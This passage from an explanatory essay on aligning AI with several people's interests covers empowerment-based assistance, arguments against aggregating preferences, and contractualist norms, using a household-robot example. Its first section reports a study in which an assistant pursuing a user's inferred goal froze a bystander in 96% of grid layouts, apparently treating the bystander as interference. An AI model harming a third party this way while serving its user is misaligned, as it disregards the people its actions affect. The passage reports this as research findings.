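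*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a second person. The assistant served only the user, while a bystander pursued other goals in the same five-by-five grid. The researchers measured empowerment, meaning how much information a person's actions carry about future states. Unlike Heitzig and Potham's measure, empowerment doesn't refer to goals. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment with this assistant than with one that acted at random.

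| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

By the paper's definition, any reduction counts, so an assistant that affected bystanders at random might score about 50%. Most of these rates are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm, but 96% is strong evidence. The assistant that pursued the user's inferred goal kept freezing the bystander, and Yang and colleagues suspect it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment had less reason to do this, because it was already calculating on the assumption that the bystander would move at random.

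In a further test, the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers looked at 106 layouts where serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The new objective increased that empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, and note that the measure does not determine whom to prioritise.

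### The case against aggregating preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that an AI system that serves several people shouldn't aim to satisfy their combined preferences. One reason is that a utility function can represent a person's preferences only if that person can compare any two outcomes, and some values may have no common measure.

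Suppose Chloe can't say whether a full day's sleep matters more to her than being on good terms with Ben. If she were indifferent, ten extra minutes of sleep would settle the question, but they don't. A designer could represent her view with a range instead of a single number. If R is worth between 5 and 8 to Chloe because it would please Ben, R's total for the household is between 15 and 18. Q's total is 17, so the sum can't rank the two routines until somebody decides how to trade sleep against friendship. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions suit only narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs.

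They also argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that preferences change with time and context. A system that records only the preference can't determine which reasons still apply. For example, Ana may prefer machine scrubbing because a visitor with a dust allergy is staying, and a robot that learned only the preference would keep scrubbing by machine after the visitor left. Training methods also often ignore that an annotator who judges one answer less harmful than another is applying a particular standard, and may prefer the other answer overall.

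Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also have practical and political objections to optimising everybody's combined preferences. It is computationally intractable and gives people reasons to misreport their preferences, and a single objective fits poorly with the many purposes for which people use AI. They would instead have many systems, each following norms that suit its role and that the affected people have negotiated. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would follow the ideal of a good assistant rather than simply doing whatever its user preferred at the moment.

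Defenders of aggregation can accept some of these points. They could combine considered judgements instead of quick comparisons, and use ranges where people can't compare options. Negotiating norms is also open to misreporting, since people can exaggerate how much a norm would burden them.

### From agreed norms to a decision rule

The philosophical basis for this alternative is contractualism, the view that a rule is justified if nobody it affects could reasonably reject it. One way to make this precise is to measure each person's objection to a norm by how much worse off it leaves them than their favourite norm would, and choose the norm that makes the largest objection as small as possible. This is the same calculation as minimising the largest regret of any group, which Chidambaram and colleagues proposed for language models, so it again leaves Q and R tied in the household example. A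 contractualist who uses this method is still aggregating preferences, but without counting how many people object.

Other versions try to keep more of people's reasons. In 2025, Ryan Lowe and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, Franklin and Heitzig, proposed aligning both AI systems and institutions with "thicker models of value". Heitzig and Potham worry that an AI would need an even deeper understanding of meaning to follow such models than to follow preferences. They expect their own robot to follow most helpful social norms without a separate instruction, because people achieve more of their goals when everyone behaves as others expect.

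People with very different aims can accept the same norm, such as a rule about quiet hours, and can check whether the robot is following it. But a norm leaves gaps, so the robot has to interpret it or ask. Many norms also rely on human limits. A custom that lets anyone phone a neighbour for a favour works because callers have little time. It would fail if an AI could phone every neighbour each morning.

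Defenders of aggregation mainly reply that agreeing on norms also requires a rule for when people disagree. Chloe might propose that the robot never do loud work while someone is asleep, which would rule out every routine except Q. Ben might propose that it guarantee night workers eight quiet hours, which would allow R as well. They would then disagree about norms instead of routines. If the owners rank the possible norms and want a collective ranking, Arrow's theorem applies to those rankings too.

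Requiring everyone's consent gives each owner a veto, so the result depends on what happens if they don't agree, as in bargaining. Asking instead what the owners would accept under fair conditions requires predicting their idealised judgements, which again may not converge. Contractualists can answer that people often accept a procedure, such as a vote or an elected council, even when they disagree about its results. But the outcome then depends on the procedure. For example, if the household votes, Ana and Ben can adopt a norm that allows loud work all day.
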